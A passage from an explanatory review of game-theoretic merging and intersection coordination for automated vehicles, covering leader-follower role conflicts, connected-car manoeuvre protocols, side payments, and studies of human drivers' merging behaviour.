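A lower score isn't necessarily safer, though. Two drivers with equal coefficients now always want to go first, however considerate they are. At 0.9 each, going first is worth 0.53 and going second 0.47, whereas under the simpler formula they would have waited for each other. In the 2×2 example, the area where both want to go first grows from 0.25 to 0.386. If both cars act as leaders, this is the dangerous kind of conflict, and each driver's average payoff over the whole square falls from −2.5 to about −3.6. If both act as followers, the average rises from −2.5 to about −0.1, because two followers who each want to go first only wait.

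An earlier simulation shows the same shift. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, gave each of two cars one of five altruism values and ran each of the 25 pairings 25 times. The cars conflicted in 13 pairings under the simpler formula and in nine under augmented altruism. Applying the formulas to those values shows that both cars want to go first in all nine, but in only four of the 13.

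The calculation also assumes that each driver knows the other's coefficient exactly. With that knowledge, the cars could let the less altruistic one go first, which would settle every case except a tie.

*Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, calls this assumption unrealistic. It has the merging car estimate the coefficient from the other driver's response to a small probing move, and it adds the risk of conflict to the payoff. If b is the probability that the mainline driver will act as leader, going ahead in the 2×2 example has an expected payoff of (1 − b) − 10b, or 1 − 11b. Going behind has a payoff of 0, so the merging car should go ahead only if b is below 1/11. In their simulation, the merging car probed first, then gave way if the other car was likely to claim the lead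 and merged ahead if it wasn't.

### A test with human drivers

To check whether people weigh each other's interests in this way, Geary and colleagues had 11 participants drive a simulated car with keyboard arrow keys, producing more than 1,400 trajectories in total. The participant's car and an automated car started side by side at 5 metres per second on a 100-metre road with a speed limit of 5.5 metres per second. Participants first drove the car that had to change lanes, then the car already in the target lane.

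Before each run, the participant was told to drive either "considerately" or "as if in a rush". The automated car was either aggressive or passive, and the participant didn't know which. When it was keeping its lane, the aggressive car sped up to block a lane change, and the passive car slowed down to make room.

Considerate participants consistently let the automated car go first. Participants in a rush consistently ended up ahead of a passive automated car and crashed into an aggressive one. Two leaders can therefore collide when one of them is human, at least in a simulator where a crash has no real consequences. The opposite failure, in which both cars yield, could not occur because the lane-keeping automated car changed its behavior only if the participant got ahead of it. The considerate participants' behavior is weaker evidence, since they had more or less been asked to give way.

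The next experiment tested whether people also consider the other driver's character. Each participant made four more lane changes. The experimenters said they had trained the automated car on the participant's own driving, and before each run they said they had adjusted it to be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than the participant. In fact it was the same passive car every time. Participants merged behind it when they believed it was the more aggressive driver and ahead of it when they believed the opposite.

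Geary and colleagues conclude that a driver's choice depends on both coefficients, as in augmented altruism. The experiment shows that people take account of whom they are dealing with, which the simpler formula leaves out. But it doesn't favor augmented altruism over other explanations, because anyone who wants to avoid a crash and expects the other car not to yield would also merge behind. Augmented altruism also predicts a smaller effect than the experiment found. Its threshold, 1/(2 − α₂), is never below 1/2, so a participant with a coefficient under 1/2 should have gone ahead however aggressive the other car was said to be. The experiment also had only 44 runs, at cycling speed, by people who had just been told what to expect.

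### Mismatched roles on model cars

In their September 2026 experiments at Virginia Tech, Kataria and colleagues also gave their one-tenth-scale cars incompatible roles. The cars approach the intersection on straight, crossing paths. Each car chooses an acceleration from a short list, and its controller predicts the next 1.5 seconds as if that acceleration stayed constant. A choice gets a higher penalty the further the car is from its desired speed, the harder it accelerates or brakes, and the closer it comes to the other car.

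The Nash version of the controller picks the pair of accelerations with the lowest combined cost, counting the collision term once. In the Stackelberg version, the experimenters set a switch that makes the car a leader or a follower. On the track, the cars solved the game 100 times a second from their own sensor readings, and the slowest solution took 0.76 of the 10 milliseconds available. The experimenters ran most of the cases in simulation first.

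| Case | Closest distance between centres, in simulation | Outcome on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, level start | 2.80 m | Both stop and stay stopped |
| Nash, uneven start | 2.29 m | One car passes first |
| Leader and follower, level start | 1.26 m | Leader passes first |
| Two leaders | 0.023 m | Collision |
| Two followers | Not simulated | Both stop |
| Nash against a constant-speed car | 2.29 m | Nash car gives way |
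| Leader against a constant-speed car | 1.26 m | Leader gives way |
| Nash against a car that brakes | 2.39 m | Nash car stays stopped |
| Follower against a car that brakes | 1.27 m | Follower stays stopped |
| Leader against a car that brakes | Not simulated | Leader goes |

The track results match the lane-change simulation: agreed roles give an order, two leaders collide, and two followers wait for each other.

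The simulated two-leader case probably ended in a collision, although Kataria and colleagues describe it as safely resolved, with one car yielding. In their results, the cars' centres came within 0.023 metres of each other, and a car at this scale is roughly 40 centimetres long, so the bodies must have overlapped. If one car had yielded as a follower does, the centres should have stayed about 1.26 metres apart, as they did with agreed roles. Kataria and colleagues attribute the collision on the track to errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed, and conclude that safety in simulation may not carry over to hardware. But if the simulated cars also collided, the mismatched roles explain the crash on the track without sensor noise.

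In the simulation, the leader that faced a constant-speed car had some warning, because that car was already travelling at 0.4 metres per second while the leader started from rest. Two leaders that start level have no such warning, because each predicts that the other will brake.

The follower and the Nash car each stayed stopped after its opponent braked. The follower did so because its role prescribes it. The Nash car was probably in much the same position as after a level start, with both cars slow or stationary near the intersection and a cost function that favored waiting.

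Replanning alone let a leader back down for a car that ignored it and take the opening when another car braked. When two cars started level and both stopped, replanning could not get them moving again, because the controller solved the same problem every hundredth of a second and got the same answer. Replanning also could not correct a mismatched role, because nothing a car observed could change the switch.

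These findings apply only partly to merging. At an intersection, a car can wait at the edge indefinitely, and the two paths share a single crossing point. A merging car runs out of lane, has to match the speed of the traffic, and ends up in the same lane as the other car. If it stops at the end of the ramp, it has to enter fast traffic from a standstill. Two cars also rarely start level and at rest on a motorway. Kataria and colleagues report one outcome for each case on the track and give no count of repeated runs, so their results show which failures are possible but not how often they would occur.

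### Replanning the equilibrium as well

In the lane-change simulation, the cars replanned their paths but kept their equilibrium. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it helps to reconsider the equilibrium too. Its planner can find several Nash equilibria for the same traffic situation and choose among them by any criterion the user sets. When each simulated car followed a different equilibrium without replanning, most cases ended in a collision.

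Engle and colleagues then let every car solve the game again at each step from the latest positions, with each car choosing the equilibrium that was best for itself. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision, including one in which a car merges across a second car's lane into a third lane. The exceptions were simple layouts, such as a race track on which the cars started far apart. The paper gives no counts, and the test is severe because this rule makes every car act as a leader. Still, the rule caused the collisions, and the cars applied it at every step.

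*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun et al., 2026) measured how often different rules are compatible. The study was partly a response to news reports of autonomous cars from the same company blocking each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots. In its simulation, two cars meet in a narrow corridor, and one has to pull into a side space to let the other through. In 100 runs of each pairing, cars committed to the same equilibrium always succeeded and cars committed to different ones never did.

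A priority rule that made each car yield if the other was closer succeeded in 76% of runs when both cars used it. It failed when the two distances were nearly equal and noise or delay made the cars disagree about which was closer. Li and colleagues' right-of-way list depends on similar comparisons, so it can fail in the same way, although its threshold δ makes two cars more likely to both wait than to both go. Against a car committed to one equilibrium, the priority rule succeeded in only 48 to 65% of runs.

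The method that Qi and colleagues propose leaves the order open and settles it during the encounter. Each car keeps a number z, which is positive if it is inclined to go first and negative if it is inclined to yield, and estimates the other car's z from its movement. For a merge, the numbers change according to

dz₁/dt = −d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂)),

with the same equation for the other car. The first term pulls z₁ back toward neutral at rate d. The second pushes it away from the other car's value, with a strength set by ρ and κ. Subtracting the two equations shows what happens to the difference w = z₁ − z₂. While w is small, it changes at the rate (2ρκ − d)w, so if 2ρκ is greater than d, even a slight difference grows until one car is going and the other is yielding. If the other car has already committed itself, its z stays put and the first car takes the opposite role.

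In the corridor, this method succeeded in every run, against itself and against all the other rules. Qi and colleagues also simulated an on-ramp merge, and every merge was safe in 100 runs against cars that held a random speed and 100 against cars using the same method. The simulation was simplified, though, because cars could change speed instantly. The guarantee also covers only two cars, and only when the opponent is willing to accept one of the workable orders.

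The method also needs some initial difference. If w is exactly zero, it stays zero, and two perfectly matched cars remain undecided. Qi and colleagues supplied that difference by giving each car a random initial leaning, as the 20-centimetre head start did on the Virginia Tech track.

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) takes a related approach, in which both drivers may start in the same role. Each driver forms a belief about the other's role and, with some probability, switches to the complementary one. He, Dong and Li tested this at a simulated intersection, where the automated car plans its trajectory so that the human driver will see it as the leader and give way.

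## How connected cars agree on a merging order

One of Geary and colleagues' remedies for role conflict was to let the cars negotiate before they act, which requires a common set of messages. Two standards bodies have been working on such messages. *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), from the American engineering society SAE, covers protocols and messages for cars that communicate directly with each other. The British standards body BSI lists this first edition as current. The European telecommunications standards institute, ETSI, is at an earlier stage. Its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024) is a study meant to prepare a specification.

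ETSI uses four classes of cooperation from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). In status-sharing, a car reports its position and speed. In intent-sharing, it also announces what it plans to do. In agreement-seeking, which covers an ordinary merge, it proposes a joint manoeuvre that the others can accept or refuse. In the prescriptive class, an authority such as a police car gives an instruction that the others normally have to follow.

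### From request to lane change

Traffic law supplies the starting roles. The car with lower priority, which on a motorway is normally the merging car, has to resolve any conflict itself unless the other car agrees to help. A merge then goes as follows:

1. Both cars regularly broadcast a reference trajectory, meaning the path and speeds they currently plan. It has to be free of conflicts, so a merging car without a gap must plan to slow down or wait.
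2. The merging car adds a requested trajectory, which it would prefer to drive but which the mainline car is blocking. The request carries an identification number.
3. The mainline car checks whether the request collides with its own reference trajectory. If it does, the car looks for ways to make room and works out what they would cost.
4. If the cost is low enough, the mainline car broadcasts a new reference trajectory that leaves room, along with an acceptance. Otherwise it keeps its plan and sends a refusal that quotes the request's number.
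5. After an acceptance, the merging car adopts the requested trajectory as its reference trajectory. The mainline car opens the gap, and the merging car confirms with its own sensors that the gap is there.
6. The merging car changes lanes while both cars keep broadcasting. They can absorb small deviations, but a large one may require a new request.

The mainline car can also start the exchange by offering a gap, or answer a request with a counterproposal. If more than one other car is involved, agreement can take several rounds. Several national and European research projects have tested such messages.

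If the mainline car refuses the request, the merging car keeps its existing reference trajectory, so it needs no emergency plan. If the request never arrives, the mainline car continues and the merging car goes behind. If the acceptance never arrives, the mainline car makes room while the merging car holds back, and each loses 1 in the 2×2 example. The next broadcast can resolve this, because the mainline car's changed trajectory counts as an acceptance even without an explicit message. As long as both cars follow the rules, a lost message can cause hesitation but not the outcome worth −10.

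The cars may also disagree about whether there is a conflict. ETSI gives the example of a merging car that accepts a time to collision below 1 second, while the mainline car requires a longer one. The merging car therefore detects no conflict. If the conflict persists, both cars have to use a fallback, typically slowing down, regardless of which has priority.

The agreement isn't binding in the game-theoretic sense, because each car stays responsible for its own driving and can change its plan after accepting. Once the merging car is moving over, a mainline car has little reason to break the agreement, because doing so would risk a crash. Before the lane change, though, it can still close the gap again and get a payoff of 1 by going first. The sensor check in step 5 protects the merging car against this.

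ETSI also lists more mundane ways an exchange can fail. Cars periodically change the identity they use on the radio, and a change during a merge could confuse the partner, so ETSI suggests keeping the identity fixed until the manoeuvre is over. A positioning error can make a car appear to be in the wrong lane. A human driver may not follow the trajectory the car announced, so the messages should indicate whether a human is driving. Radio delay is a smaller problem, since a message takes a few milliseconds to travel between nearby cars, although processing at both ends adds to this.

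### What the mainline car's consent costs

Step 4 depends on what "low enough" means. ETSI's optional extension gives each trajectory a cooperation cost between −1 and 1. A cost of −1 is for the best trajectory the car could drive if every other equipped car fully accommodated it, and 1 is for the most costly trajectory it would accept to help another car. If a car's planner gives these two trajectories costs of 10 and 30, and slowing down for the merging car costs 25, proportional scaling gives slowing down a cooperation cost of 0.5.

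A car can use other cars' costs to choose between their competing requests. In one of ETSI's examples, an obstacle closes a lane, and the car stuck behind it wants the same gap as a car from another lane. The stuck car's cost is much higher without help than with it, so the car making room accepts its request and refuses the other.

The scale has no standard formula, however, and ETSI expects different manufacturers to give the same trajectory different costs, so a benefit of 0.5 to one car can't be compared with a cost of 0.5 to another. Because the costs are subjective, other cars can't check them, and a manufacturer could exaggerate them to get its cars more gaps. The cars need a common unit to decide whether a merge is worthwhile for both of them together and how to share the benefit.

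### Side payments

Time is the simplest such unit. Suppose that merging now instead of waiting saves the merging car 4 seconds and delays the mainline car by 1.5 seconds. The pair gains a surplus of 2.5 seconds, but the mainline car has no reason to agree without a side payment, which is a transfer from one player to another as part of an agreement. Any payment worth between 1.5 and 4 seconds leaves both cars better off. A payment worth 2.75 seconds splits the surplus equally, so each car gains the equivalent of 1.25 seconds. The payment could be money or credit toward a later merge.

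Two standard solutions from cooperative game theory give the same answer. The Nash bargaining solution picks the payment p that maximises the product of the two gains, (4 − p)(p − 1.5), and the maximum is at p = 2.75. The Shapley value imagines the players joining a group one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each player the average of what they add on joining. Let v(S) be what a group S can gain by itself. Here, each car alone gains 0 and the pair gains 2.5. The merging car adds 0 if it joins first and 2.5 if it joins second, so its share is 1.25. For any two players,

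φ₁ = ½·v(1) + ½·[v(1,2) − v(2)] = v(1) + ½·[v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2)].

Each player therefore gets what they could have had alone plus half the surplus.

The calculation assumes that the mainline car has the right of way. If the merging car had priority instead, the mainline car would offer compensation worth at most 1.5 seconds to go first, and the merging car would require at least 4 seconds, so they would not make a deal. The merging car goes first either way, but it compensates the mainline car only if the mainline car has priority.

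A deal between two cars can also harm others. If three cars behind the mainline car each lose 1 second when it slows down, the total loss, including the mainline car's own 1.5 seconds, is 4.5 seconds, which is more than the merging car saves. The two cars would still agree, because the delay behind them affects neither of them.

With a third car, the Shapley value no longer splits the gain equally. Suppose a car in the next lane can make room for the mainline car to move over instead of braking, which raises the total gain from 2.5 to 3.4 seconds. No other pair or single car can gain anything. The third car adds 0.9 seconds if it joins last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, and nothing otherwise, so its share is 0.3. The merging car and the mainline car get 1.55 each. An equal split would give each car 1.13, so the first two would gain more by leaving the third out and sharing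 their 2.5 seconds.

### Coalitions that form and break up

*Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to a motorway with two main lanes and a ramp. V1 is on the ramp, V2 is the mainline car beside it, and V3 is in the far lane. V2 can speed up, slow down or change lanes, but changing lanes affects V3.

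Each car has a cost function that combines safety, comfort and efficiency, with weights that depend on its driving style. An aggressive car puts 0.8 of the weight on efficiency and 0.1 on each of the others. A moderate car puts 0.5 on safety, 0.3 on comfort and 0.2 on efficiency, and a conservative car puts 0.7 on safety, 0.2 on comfort and 0.1 on efficiency. A car acting alone minimises its own cost, while a coalition minimises the sum of its members' costs. Both use model predictive control (MPC), predicting five steps ahead.

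Coalitions combine if their joint cost is no higher than the sum of their separate costs. Hang and colleagues also require that no member's share of the joint cost, set by the Shapley value, exceed what its cost would be alone. Their algorithm starts with all the cars in one coalition and removes any whose share is too high. With three cars, if one is removed, the other two stay together, and if two are removed, all three act alone. Cars that follow each other closely in the same lane and have the same driving style count as one player.

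Hang and colleagues simulated three cars, first with all of them moderate and then with an aggressive V1. The costs have no physical unit.

| | All moderate: alone | All moderate: together | V1 aggressive: alone | V1 aggressive: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V1** | 62,598 | 62,196 | 71,527 | 72,903 |
| **V2** | 55,560 | 55,086 | 68,933 | 67,071 |
| **V3** | 48,521 | 47,983 | 65,914 | 64,297 |
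| **Total** | 166,679 | 165,265 | 206,374 | 204,271 |

Cooperation lowers the total cost by only about 1% in both cases. When V1 is aggressive, the group slows it down and V1's cost rises by 1,376, so Hang and colleagues conclude that V1 would not join the group.

That conclusion compares V1's driving cost with and without the group, so it leaves out side payments. V2 and V3 together save 3,479, more than enough to compensate V1. If no pair of cars could save anything without the third, the Shapley value would split the total saving of 2,103 equally, and V1's share of the cost would be 71,527 − 701 = 70,826. V1's driving cost would be 72,903, and it would receive 2,077 from the others. If no group costs more than its separate parts, a player's Shapley share is never higher than its cost alone, so a car would have no reason to leave. The break-ups that Hang and colleagues report therefore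 show what happens when cars coordinate without compensating each other.

Another simulation used five cars, with a second car behind V1 and another behind V3. When all five were moderate, they formed a single coalition. V2 slowed down to make room, then moved into the far lane. When V3 and the car behind it were aggressive, they left the coalition and did not let V2 in, so V2 could only slow down, and the ramp cars sped up to keep a safe distance. When only V2 was conservative, it acted alone and slowed down instead of changing lanes. Each step took about 0.07 seconds to compute.

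The grouping adapts to the mix of drivers, but the program receives each driver's style before the encounter and does not revise it. All the cars in these simulations were automated and connected. According to Hang and colleagues, an earlier cooperative-game controller for ramp merging (Jing et al., 2019) reduced fuel consumption and travel time and improved comfort.

### The order with the lowest total cost

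A designer can also choose whatever is best for the group without working out each car's share. In Ladino and Wang (2020), *A Dynamic Game Formulation for Cooperative Lane Change Strategies at Highway Merges*, and a later version, Ladino and Wang (2021), *Game theoretic lane change strategy for cooperative vehicles under perfect information*, the cars choose when to change lanes to minimise their joint cost. A car's cost rises when it drives below its desired speed, differs in speed from the car ahead, changes speed sharply, leaves its preferred lane or changes lanes. A merging car's cost also depends on its position in the acceleration lane, to encourage it to merge early.

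In the first of two simulated cases, the mainline car travels at 30 metres per second, and the merging car is 5 metres ahead of it at 25 metres per second. The merging car would do best if the mainline car moved to the next lane at once. But that would give the mainline car a cost of 50, and the joint cost is lower if the mainline car stays in its lane and passes while the merging car waits 7 seconds. In the second case, the merging car starts 15 metres ahead. Passing is no longer safe, and the best joint plan is for both cars to change lanes immediately. Starting the merging car 10 metres further forward therefore reverses the order, with the same game and weights.

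Ladino and Wang point out that in the first case, the merging car goes ahead under first-in-first-out, a common rule in cooperative merging systems. This is best for the merging car but not for the group. ETSI has a similar rule: when two cars have an equal right to the same gap, the one that announces its intention first gets it.

In the second case, the mainline car gives up its preferred lane and gets nothing in return. Ladino and Wang regard such sacrifices as part of cooperation. But if the protocol lets each car refuse, the mainline car may do so, and reaching the system optimum then requires either side payments or an authority that can impose it. Both cases also assume that every car knows the others' positions, speeds and costs exactly.

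The search method can also affect the merging order. The algorithm in the 2020 paper improves one car's lane-change decision while holding the other's fixed, then switches, and repeats until neither improves. This kind of search can get stuck on an order with a lower joint payoff. Suppose ahead/yield in the 2×2 example gave the merging car 3 instead of 1, raising the joint payoff to 3 while behind/continue stayed at 1. A search that started at behind/continue would stay there because it is still an equilibrium. A program can check every option for two cars, but this becomes difficult with many cars or a long planning horizon.

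### Searching through the possible orders

Ten cars meeting at a merge can go in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) presents Branch and Play, an algorithm that finds the order with the lowest total cost without evaluating all of them. It treats the encounter as a Stackelberg game with one level for each vehicle, instead of just a leader and a follower.

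Solving such a game is usually very hard. Hu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the vehicles affect each other only through the risk of collision. Each vehicle then plans its trajectory once, avoiding those ahead of it in the order and ignoring those behind it. If every follower takes enough care to avoid the leader, the leader can't gain by slightly changing its trajectory, so the result is at least a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

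The search builds the order one vehicle at a time. Suppose the program has found an order for cars A, B and C with a total delay of 3 seconds. It then tries putting A first, requiring B and C to avoid A but not each other. If this causes a delay of 4 seconds, the delay can't be lower once B and C also have to avoid each other, so the program can discard both orders that start with A. If the paths of B and C don't conflict, their relative order doesn't matter, and the program needs to check only one version. This second shortcut halved the average computing time.

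Branch and Play is guaranteed to find the best order only if it finds the best trajectory for each vehicle. The fast planner that Hu and colleagues use finds a locally good trajectory, so Branch and Play can occasionally discard the best order. In the worst case it still has to check every order, but in their tests it took only a fraction of the time that would require.

Most of the measurements come from simulated air traffic, with several aircraft flying on collision courses. Hu and colleagues compared four planning methods in 100 random trials for each number of aircraft. A trial timed out if any aircraft had not arrived within 55 seconds.

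| | 4 aircraft: average time | 4 aircraft: time-outs | 6 aircraft: average time | 6 aircraft: time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Branch and Play** | 20.4 s | 0% | 22.2 s | 2% |
| **First come, first served** | 25.8 s | 1% | 31.8 s | 9% |
| **Random order** | 25.0 s | 0% | 33.6 s | 20% |
| **Nash equilibrium, no order** | 44.5 s | 36% | 50.9 s | 96% |

With four aircraft, first come, first served was no better than a random order. Any fixed order did far better than a Nash planner without one, and Hu and colleagues attribute the planner's poor result to having no one to enforce an order. Branch and Play's advantage grew with the number of aircraft. Going from four to six added less than 2 seconds to its average time, but about 6 seconds to that of first come, first served.

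Hu and colleagues also tested the method on a merge with four one-tenth-scale trucks, two on a model highway and two about to join it. A desktop computer worked out the order and broadcast it, and each truck planned its own trajectory. The computer started with a random order. After 2 seconds, it moved a highway truck ahead of a merging truck so that the highway truck could keep its speed. Three seconds later, it calculated that the other merging truck could reach the merge point before the second highway truck, and swapped those two. The second highway truck gave way, and the merge went smoothly.

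In a roundabout test, the computer made a truck already in the roundabout give way to two about to enter, against the usual traffic rules, because this saved the fleet time. The test was a single demonstration without a comparison method, and all the trucks belonged to one operator. Competing companies would have less reason to accept an order that helped each other's trucks.

One computer sets the order, so the trucks can switch roles during the encounter without conflict, as long as they all receive the update. If the merging truck receives an update to go first but the highway truck misses it, both act as leaders. The acceptance step in ETSI's exchange guards against this because the merging truck would wait for the highway truck to change its announced trajectory before going ahead.

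### An unconnected driver in the gap

Cars can agree on a merging order only when at least two connected cars meet at the merge. If 30% of cars are connected and spread randomly through the traffic, both the merging car and the mainline car beside it will be connected in about 9 of every 100 encounters.

Roadside equipment can help in the 21 encounters in which only the mainline car is connected. In ETSI's motorway example, a roadside unit sends a connected mainline car a request to slow down slightly and open a gap in front of it. The merging car doesn't need a radio, because its driver only has to notice the gap. In a similar example at an intersection, the unit uses a camera to detect the turn signal, which shows what the driver wants to do. In the other 70 encounters, the mainline car has no radio and can't receive a request.

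Connected cars can still share what their sensors see. A merging car can therefore learn the position and speed of an unconnected car hidden behind a truck, but not whether that car's driver will make room.

An unconnected driver can also take a gap that connected cars have negotiated. ETSI lists this as a risk, and when it happens the agreement lapses and ordinary traffic rules apply. If the cars have agreed on a side payment, they also need a rule for who bears the loss. In the earlier example, if the merging car pays 2.75 seconds only when it gets the gap, the mainline car loses 1.5 seconds whenever another driver takes it. Agreeing is then worthwhile for the mainline car only if the chance of that is below 45%. If the merging car pays in advance, it takes the risk instead, and agreeing is worthwhile for it only if the chance is below 31%.

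A connected merging car next to an unconnected mainline car can look for a connected car further back if it has enough lane left. Otherwise it has to estimate the mainline driver's intentions from how that driver's car moves, as it would without a radio.

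## Do human drivers take fixed roles when they merge?

A planner that interacts with unconnected drivers must assume something about how they decide who goes first. Stackelberg planners assume a leader and a follower who keep their roles for the whole merge, while simultaneous Nash planners assume no roles. Both assume that each driver picks the action with the best payoff. Researchers have tested these assumptions by timing drivers' actions in recorded traffic, putting pairs of drivers in a simulator, and fitting game-theoretic models to real trajectories.

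### Who acts first in recorded traffic

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, measured the timing in six public collections of vehicle trajectories from motorways, city streets, intersections and roundabouts. Their method has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cars heading for the same space. For merging and crossing cars, the two must reach it within 1 second of each other.
2. Keep a pair only if at least one car's speed changes much more than it usually does when no other car is involved.
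3. Compare each car's speed with a reference speed that allows for its lane, the bends and any stop lines. A behavioral onset is the moment when the two start to differ by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 400 milliseconds.
4. Call the event concurrent if all the changes fall within 400 milliseconds of each other, sequential if one car's change clearly comes first, and one-sided if only one car changes.

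This gave almost 11,900 events, of which about 3,300 were merges. A merge here is any case where a car moves toward the lane of another car going the same way, so ordinary lane changes count as well as on-ramp merges.

| Dataset | Concurrent merges | Sequential merges | One-sided merges | Sequential merges with a stable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INTERACTION** | 59% | 37% | 4% | 87% |
| **highD** | 44% | 48% | 8% | 97% |
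| **inD** | 54% | 45% | 1% | 81% |
| **rounD** | 51% | 45% | 5% | 96% |
| **Waymo Open Motion** | 52% | 41% | 6% | 81% |
| **nuPlan** | 58% | 34% | 9% | 92% |

Li and colleagues count an order as stable if it reverses at most once. Multiplying the second and fourth columns gives the share of all merges that were sequential, meaning one car acted first, and then had a stable order. This share ranges from 31% to 46%. The highest figure comes from highD, the German motorway collection, which has only 63 merges. Thirty of those were sequential, and 29 of the 30 had a stable order.

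Li and colleagues take the concurrent events as support for simultaneous games and the stable sequential ones as support for leader-follower games. The first inference is weak because "simultaneous" in game theory describes what each player knows rather than when they act. If both drivers know that the mainline car has priority, they may adjust at the same time and still be leader and follower. The driver who adjusts first also may not pass first, as when a mainline driver slows down to let another car in.

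Li and colleagues also measured how often one car responded to the other. After one car's onset, they searched the next 2 seconds for a new, sustained change in the other car's speed that was larger than its earlier fluctuations. Across all types of interaction, the average response rate was 41% (95% confidence interval 35 to 46%). The other 59% were cars that had already changed speed before the onset. The calculation leaves out cars that never reacted, and counting them would lower the rate.

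Li and colleagues stress that the timing of visible behavior does not establish how drivers decide, what they know, what they value or whether they reach an equilibrium. A driver who speeds up 1 second after another car brakes may be responding to the braking, or may have already planned to speed up there.

### Pairs of drivers in a simulator

Recorded traffic also can't show how the same two drivers would have settled a merge from a different starting position. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, controlled the starting conditions. Two people sat in the same room, separated by a curtain and wearing noise-cancelling headphones, and each saw a top-down view of two lanes joining at a point. They controlled their cars with pedals and did not steer. The cars first drove through a tunnel at about 10 metres per second. The drivers took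 control once both cars had left it, on average 4.9 seconds before the merge point.

The experimenters told the drivers to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision, and said that neither had the right of way. The steering wheel vibrated if a driver strayed from the initial speed, and both drivers had to wait 20 seconds after a collision. Nine pairs drove 11 starting conditions 10 times each, 990 runs in total. Every condition would have ended in a collision if neither driver had acted. The conditions differed in the cars' relative speed (zero or 0.8 metres per second) and in projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed.

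The drivers collided in 28 runs. According to the study's preprint, *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), 12 of these collisions were in the three conditions with a projected headway of zero. The collision rate was 4.4% in those conditions and 2.2% in the other eight.

Position and speed largely decided who went first. In ten conditions, the cars started with different positions or speeds. In five of these, the same driver went first in every collision-free run by every pair, and in a sixth there was one exception. In the other four, one driver went first in a large majority of runs. The split was close to half and half only when the cars were evenly matched.

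Siebinga and colleagues fitted a formula for the odds that the left driver goes first:

log-odds = −0.32 + 1.15h − 3.41Δv,

where h is the left car's projected headway in metres and Δv is how much faster it is in metres per second. The constant is not statistically different from zero. Without it, a projected headway of 4 metres at equal speeds gives the left driver a 99% chance of going first. A driver who is 0.8 metres per second faster but has no projected headway has a 6% chance.

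Extra speed lowers a car's chance of going first in the formula because a faster car must start further back to reach the merge point at the same moment. With about 5 seconds to go, h is roughly s + 5Δv, where s is the car's lead when the drivers take control. Substituting this into the formula turns the last two terms into 1.15s + 2.34Δv, so if the cars start level, the faster one tends to go first. One metre per second of extra speed raises the chance as much as about 2 metres of starting lead, although it would gain the car 5 metres over 5 seconds. The drivers in effect looked about 2 seconds ahead and gave more weight to who was in front at the time.

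Personal differences mattered less. The formula's constant varied between pairs by the equivalent of about 1.2 metres of projected headway. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that giving each driver different payoffs helps a model only when the cars are closely matched. But their drivers had no reason to hurry, most pairs already knew each other, and each person merged against the same partner 110 times. In Geary and colleagues' test, participants told to drive as if in a rush crashed into a car that blocked them, so motivation can override position.

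The drivers also tended to start with compatible plans. In most runs without a collision, the driver who ended up first began by accelerating and the other began by braking, often as soon as they took control. They had settled on roles before either could respond to the other's pedals. The timing rules for recorded traffic would classify many of these runs as concurrent, even though each driver had a clear role.

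Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, re-analysed the 962 collision-free runs and found that both drivers changed speed substantially in only 53% of them.

The experiment deliberately left out right of way, which matters on a motorway. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes a simulator study with a proper highway lane, where the car already on the highway stayed ahead of the merging car most of the time. Yoo and Langari's rule that the merging car always leads therefore has little support as a description of which driver usually goes first.

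### Bursts of constant acceleration

In the simulator's direct recordings of how drivers controlled their cars, they typically held one level of acceleration or braking and then switched abruptly to another. A graph of their speed over time therefore rose and fell in straight lines, forming triangles. A driver who continuously minimised the squared deviation from a desired speed, as many game models assume, would produce a smooth curve.

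Siebinga and colleagues compare this to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. A driver finds a workable plan and keeps it until it stops working. In the preprint, they accept game theory for cars that can communicate with each other but advise caution about using it to predict human drivers.

The finding is mainly relevant to games that calculate a driver's acceleration at every moment. A game like Kita's determines only who goes first and doesn't predict how drivers accelerate or brake. Siebinga and colleagues note that the strong effect of the starting positions agrees with Kita's model.

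### A model based on communication and risk

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, then built a model in which neither driver considers the other's payoffs. Each simulated driver goes through the same cycle:

1. **Plan.** The driver picks one constant acceleration for the next 6 seconds that minimises the sum of (v − v_d)² + a², where v is speed, v_d is the desired speed and a is acceleration. This cost has no term for collisions.
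2. **Communication.** The driver watches the other car's position, speed and acceleration, with some error in the speed. The car's motion is the only message.
3. **Belief.** The driver expects the other car to keep its average acceleration from the last 4 seconds, and forms a range of positions where it could be.
4. **Risk.** The driver works out the probability that the two cars will overlap. If it exceeds a personal upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings the risk down. If it stays below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver goes back to the desired speed.

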